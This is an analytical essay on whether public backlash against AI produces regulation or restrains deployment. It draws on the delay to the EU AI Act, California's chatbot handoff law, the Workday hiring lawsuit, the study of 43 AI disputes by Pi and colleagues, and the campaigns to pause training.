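The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets a loan. Companies must test these systems, document them and make sure that a person can oversee them. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amending law, in force since July, postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies and several governments had argued, correctly, that the technical standards were not ready.

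The Swiss survey found that people had come to want more human control over decisions such as hiring and lending. Switzerland is not in the EU, but opinion in neighbouring EU countries is unlikely to be very different. Rejected job applicants did not protest against the delay in large numbers. Most would not know that an AI system had sorted their applications, so they had nothing specific to complain about.

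The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus, agreed on 21 October 2026, covers AI training as well as cookies. According to Cornelißen, it would let a company rely on its "legitimate interest" to develop and run AI using personal data without asking for consent. The company would still have to weigh that interest against the interests of the people whose data it used, and they could object. If it found sensitive information, such as health records, in its training data, it would have to delete that information or, where that was impossible, keep it out of the AI's answers.

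Many AI companies already rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for AI training, but lawyers disagree about whether they may. The new text would allow it, and people who did not want their data used would have to opt out. Few people will use a right to object if they do not know which companies hold their old posts and photographs.

Most of the resistance came from privacy groups such as noyb, with little from the public. Ströbele Romero reports that Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia also objected to the training clause. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but Germany had pushed harder than anyone to loosen the GDPR further, so its vote was not a win for the campaigners. The European Parliament has yet to take a position, and the two members leading its work on the package disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, refuses any compromise on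 data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, calls for real deregulation.

### Does backlash bring regulation?

Brookings argued in May 2025 that public anger about AI does lead to law, partly because politicians who dismiss public worries risk losing credibility. Congress was then considering the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Brookings predicted that a backlash could reverse the industry's gains. That forecast has held up well, since the Senate rejected the ban five weeks later and the data-centre votes followed the next year.

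General alarm about AI is a much less convincing explanation for the laws. If alarm produced law, laws would track its rise and be strongest where the public agrees most. American concern jumped in 2023 and then stayed level, while the laws arrived in 2025 and 2026. Eighty-six per cent of Americans favour independent safety standards, a larger share than opposes a local data centre in any of these polls, yet Congress has not imposed such standards. In Europe, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and governments began loosening it after the public had become more worried.

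In 2025, California and New York adopted general AI laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators, researchers and safety groups did more to bring these laws about than any popular outcry did. The laws don't go as far as the independent standards in the Quinnipiac question. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it.

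Four years may be too short a time to judge the Brookings view. Americans waited twelve years after the first federal law on sales calls for a do-not-call list that worked, and longer for safer cars. But Brookings set no deadline, so any year without a law can count as too early, which makes its claim hard to test.

The American cases better fit a narrower claim. Legislators acted when the people complaining could point to a particular girl, a dead child or a field outside town, and when the remedy cost the industry fairly little or the industry had no political allies. When an AI system quietly denies someone a loan, that person has nothing similar to point to, and Europe has postponed the rules written for such people.

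## Could backlash discipline the deployment of AI?

People sometimes successfully challenge AI systems they can hardly see. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) compared 43 disputes to work out why some challenges succeed and others stall. Their cases include a lawsuit over software that screens job applicants and an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models.

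### What 43 disputes have in common

The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit". They added cases from news reports and two earlier academic collections, for a total of 87 candidates. They kept only disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or public body, which excluded manifestos and general complaints online. They stopped adding cases when they were no longer learning anything new from them. One researcher classified every dispute, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 disputes, mostly because the second reader had found sources that the first had missed.

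Many of the 43 disputes are not consumer backlash. Employees, unions and regulators started some of them, and the target was often a government.

Institutions that faced a challenge used six main tactics.

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a fare, was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at an American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
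| Limit who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, said an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York |
| Defend the system | Arkansas officials called a formula that cut home-care hours "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Withhold information | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse staff and carried on in the meantime |

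Several of these arguments eventually failed. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer, and a court rejected Clearview's claim. But answering them took the challengers time, and getting a ruling or settlement carried out can take years. Idaho residents sued over the care formula in 2012 and won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace it. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt over the delays, and the work was still unfinished in 2026.

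Pi and colleagues name five factors that help explain the outcomes. Challengers did better when they could trace a definite harm to a particular institution, and when individuals, campaign groups and the press joined forces. It helped if the institution could give way easily because it had another way of doing the job. Someone also had to be able to enforce the result. Framing also mattered. The Idaho residents could not examine a secret formula, so they argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest its decisions, and that argument led to the settlement.

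The researchers think strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another, so a large coalition achieves little if nobody can enforce what it wins. But they drew the factors from the cases the factors are meant to explain, and nobody has tested them on new disputes.

### Quick wins and stalled campaigns

The British government backed down within days over its A-level algorithm. In 2020 the pandemic stopped students from sitting A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. The algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of them and affected state schools most. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the system "robust", but students protested and threatened legal action, and the government went back to the teachers' grades.

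All the conditions for a quick win were present. Each student had a result to complain about and one institution to blame, and the government already had the teachers' grades to use instead. Pi and colleagues found the same combination in three other disputes that ended within a year. One concerned a Stanford hospital formula that left junior doctors out of the first Covid vaccinations. The others concerned the eating-disorder charity's chatbot, which gave out weight-loss tips, and a Korean chatbot called Lee Luda, which produced hate speech. (Lee Luda came back in a new version in 2022.)

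They contrast these with three campaigns that stalled despite wide publicity. Consumer groups opposed facial recognition in São Paulo's metro. Google and Amazon employees protested against Project Nimbus, the companies' cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. No pause followed, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

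In these three cases, the harm campaigners feared was mostly in the future, and they were asking the institution to give up something it was determined to keep. But four quick wins and three stalled campaigns are only an illustration. The study's table lists 13 disputes as over in the year they began, and one of them, the pause letter, ended quickly because it failed.

The study can't show how often challenges to AI succeed either. Institutions abandoned the disputed system in 16 of its 43 cases (37 per cent), and six cases ended with a symbolic response or none. But some of the cases came from research on institutions' decisions to discontinue algorithms, which naturally includes many cases where the algorithm was abandoned.

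Publicity also distorts the figure. Suppose people start 1,000 disputes and win 100, and the press reports 60 of the wins but only 45 of the 900 failures. Someone relying on press reports would calculate a success rate of 57 per cent (60 wins in 105 disputes), when the true rate is 10 per cent. Press reports could also understate the success rate, because a company that quietly fixes a problem after a few private complaints leaves no public dispute to count. Pi and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and acknowledge that it favours high-profile cases.

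The five factors are more useful as a checklist. The table applies them to three uses of AI.

| | AI on the phone and in customer service | Software that screens job applicants | Training more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people trace the harm? | Yes, during the call | Rarely | It has not happened yet |
| Who is in the coalition? | Customers and unions | Applicants, their lawyers and some regulators | Researchers and campaigners |
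| What would giving way cost? | Wages for more staff | Slower hiring, or changes to the software | A company's place in the race |
| Who can enforce a limit? | Prosecutors, and people who get illegal calls | Courts, slowly | Nobody who can order a pause |
| How can people frame the complaint? | A right to talk to a person | Existing discrimination law | A danger to everyone |

### Customers who want a person

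Consumer anger has the best chance of producing a lasting rule in customer service, because the people who suffer know it immediately. *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), a document the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote for legislators, says of customer service chatbots that "everybody hates them".

*Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey of 1,001 American adults commissioned by the AI company Parloa. Respondents' most common complaint about customer service, chosen by 25.9 per cent, was talking to a bot that did not understand them, just ahead of long waits at 22.8 per cent. But 85 per cent said they were likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Although this result suits Parloa, which sells such systems, it is plausible that many people mainly object to poor service.

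Callers' choices are better evidence than a survey. People who ring 311, the number for non-emergency requests in Riverside, California, can use an AI system, but 93 per cent choose a human instead, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). They may prefer people, or they may only expect poor service because of their experience with earlier machines. If their experience is the reason, the backlash will fade as the systems improve.

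California enacted a law on customer service chatbots on 28 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must not pass off a chatbot as human, and must give customers a way to ask for a person during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to arrange an appointment. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

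The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre staff, sponsored the bill. The union wanted to protect jobs and customers wanted their problems fixed, so their alliance resembled Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers. The union gave scattered customers the organised backer that Olson would have expected them to lack.

Business groups weakened the bill but did not stop it. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, complained on behalf of an industry coalition that the bill covered even free services. The Reason Foundation testified in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that the time limits were too rigid and would be hard to enforce. Legislators raised the early draft's five-minute limit to 15, added the words "good faith effort", excluded free services and left enforcement to public prosecutors.

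New York City has proposed its own rule, which *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026) describes as an attempt to end the "doom loop" of irrelevant menus. According to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a post on the commentator's blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, a company with no route to a human would have to rebut a presumption that it was deceiving its customers. It would also have to log what happened to each customer. The blog notes that the logs would record whether a customer reached a person but not whether that person solved the problem, so a company could comply by hiring a few people with no power to do anything.

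Backlash will therefore probably win customers a lasting right to reach a human at large companies. It is unlikely to save most call-centre jobs, because neither rule limits how many customers a company sends to a machine first.

The law already requires a company to get written consent before using an artificial voice, including an AI agent's, in a sales call. Like the registry, that rule will restrain identifiable businesses far better than callers who hide their identity. AI also makes hidden calls more profitable, because a machine that can hold a conversation doesn't need a salesperson to take over.

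### Applicants who are not the customers

Employers buy hiring software, but the applicants it screens don't choose it. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Mobley says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026).

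Workday answered that it only supplies tools and that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday might have acted as the employers' agent. Pi and colleagues overstate this ruling when they say the court rejected Workday's argument, because the court has not yet decided whether anyone discriminated. In 2025 the court let other applicants join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 a judge also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there.

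On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported being rejected or hearing nothing both from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

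That may prove to be a good defence. It also explains why there is so little information to provoke public anger here, because an applicant who hears nothing cannot tell whether software, a recruiter or nobody at all read the application. Even the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data produced in the court process did not include it.

A boycott would not help job applicants, because more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software and an applicant who avoided them all would mostly hurt themselves. Suing alone is hardly better. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, explains that the case will split into individual suits if Workday wins its motion. If a statistical study of the software cost $1.5 million, 15,000 people could share the cost for $100 each, but almost none of them could pay for it alone.

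Pressure on employers looks more promising. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This gives employers there a reason to ask how AI software works before buying it.

Consumer backlash alone is unlikely to discipline the use of hiring software. Liability might, but a lot depends on whether applicants can sue as a group. A judge is due to hear arguments on that question on 9 March 2027.

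### A harm that lies ahead

Training more capable models does worst on the checklist. People who fear it mostly fear what future systems will do, so they can't point to anyone it has already harmed. A company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, and nobody had the power to make all of them stop at once. The pause letter also came more from researchers and executives than from users, who would have noticed nothing if the laboratories had agreed to it.

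A more dramatic protest did no better. In 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for 30 days to demand that Anthropic pause its work until safety rules were in place. Pi and colleagues found no report that the company held talks with him.

Residents who block data centres can make training slower or more expensive. But if developers solved the problems with noise, water and utility bills, most of that opposition could disappear while the models grew more powerful.

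Public anger therefore cannot be the main check on training, because it reacts to harm that has already happened. That worked in the A-level dispute, where the government could correct the grades within days, but some of the harms that people fear from advanced AI would be much harder to reverse. Leaded petrol is a closer comparison, since nobody could see the damage until long after the fuel was in common use. Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners facing this kind of problem first build up evidence and procedural safeguards, for example through coordinated requests for government records. The advice is sensible, but it is work for organisations and gives ordinary customers little to do.

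### How much pressure can customers apply?

There is good reason to expect more from backlash against AI than from earlier consumer revolts. Chatbot users can cancel a subscription in minutes and try a rival, as many did during the campaign against ChatGPT, whereas Facebook's members were locked in.

Business customers may matter more. A bank that installs an AI system puts its own name on the results, and it can take a large contract elsewhere, as Coca-Cola did when Facebook's members objected to Beacon. Pressure can also work before anybody wins in court. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters while families' lawsuits against it were still pending.

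A single vivid incident can also discipline deployment in ways that years of general worry cannot. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit, and the company recalled its whole fleet to update the software.

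For most uses of AI, the arguments that backlash could not discipline deployment are stronger, because so much AI is built into other products. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription may later encounter the same model in an insurer's claims system without knowing it. The features in the Workday case came from two companies, and each employer decides whether to switch them on, so even a well-informed applicant would struggle to know whom to boycott.

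Many users want more AI. The people who campaigned to bring back GPT-4o were as angry as AI's critics, and companies can reasonably ask which group to listen to.

Large buyers can also use contract terms to protect themselves from protest. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The Project Nimbus contract, which Google and Amazon won in 2021, bars both companies from halting the service because of a boycott. Hundreds of their workers have protested since, but the contract continues.

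Backlash can also take a long time to produce rules. The Do Not Call registry came twelve years after the 1991 telephone law. A delay that long, counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, would last until late 2034, and companies will have rebuilt a great deal around AI by then. California legislators moved faster on the state's customer service law, which they introduced and passed within one two-year session, but it addressed an annoyance that almost every voter had felt.

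Backlash seems able to constrain how companies use AI with people who know they are dealing with it, including whether companies ask permission first and whether a person is available. It has much less effect on systems that judge people without their knowledge, and very little on what AI laboratories build.

### Designs that would turn anger into constraint

The design that takes the least effort is an opt-out that one person can use in seconds and that companies must obey. The registry had both features. Do Not Track was just as easy to use, but companies could ignore it. A right to reach a human is an opt-out of this kind, and its value depends on when the company offers the choice. If the choice comes first, as a plain question, many callers may decide as people in Riverside do. If it comes after six menus, a company can satisfy the wording of a law even though few callers reach a human.

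An opt-out works poorly in hiring because applicants who refuse automated screening may fear, perhaps rightly, that their applications will go to the bottom of the pile. A duty to tell applicants that software ranked them, and to keep the records, would help more because it would supply the evidence that Workday says its accusers lack.

Liability makes companies care about harm that no customer complains about, but only if the penalties are large enough and somebody brings the case. Suppose a California company handles a million requests for help a year and saves $5 on each by using AI, or $5 million. The new law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each repeat violation. If courts count each stonewalled customer as a separate violation, about 500 proven cases at the maximum penalty, or one in every 2,000 requests, would cancel out the saving. But customers cannot sue under this law, so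 the expected penalty is close to zero if prosecutors are busy with other things.

Group lawsuits solve that problem by spreading the cost of one set of lawyers over many small claims. Authors who sued Anthropic for copying pirated books reached a settlement in 2025 worth at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 500,000 works, and Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files. Hardly any author could have afforded that case alone. The case also shows the limits of liability. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors changed how Anthropic gets its books but did not stop it from training models.

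Lawsuits are also slow. Kovacic and Hyman contrast the Do Not Call rule with the US government's monopoly case against Google, filed in 2020, which they did not expect to end before 2026. They quote a lawyer who boasted in 1958 that he could drag out the simplest such case "almost to infinity". The Workday suit is in its fourth year, and the two sides are still arguing about who may take part. A rule that legislators write in advance applies to every company on the day it takes effect, although the registry's history shows how quickly a new technology can outpace such a rule.

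With the most capable models, a lawsuit would come only after the harm. California's decision to take away Cruise's permit is a better precedent. Regulators could act on public alarm at once because Cruise needed permission to put its cars on the road. American law requires no such permission to train a model.
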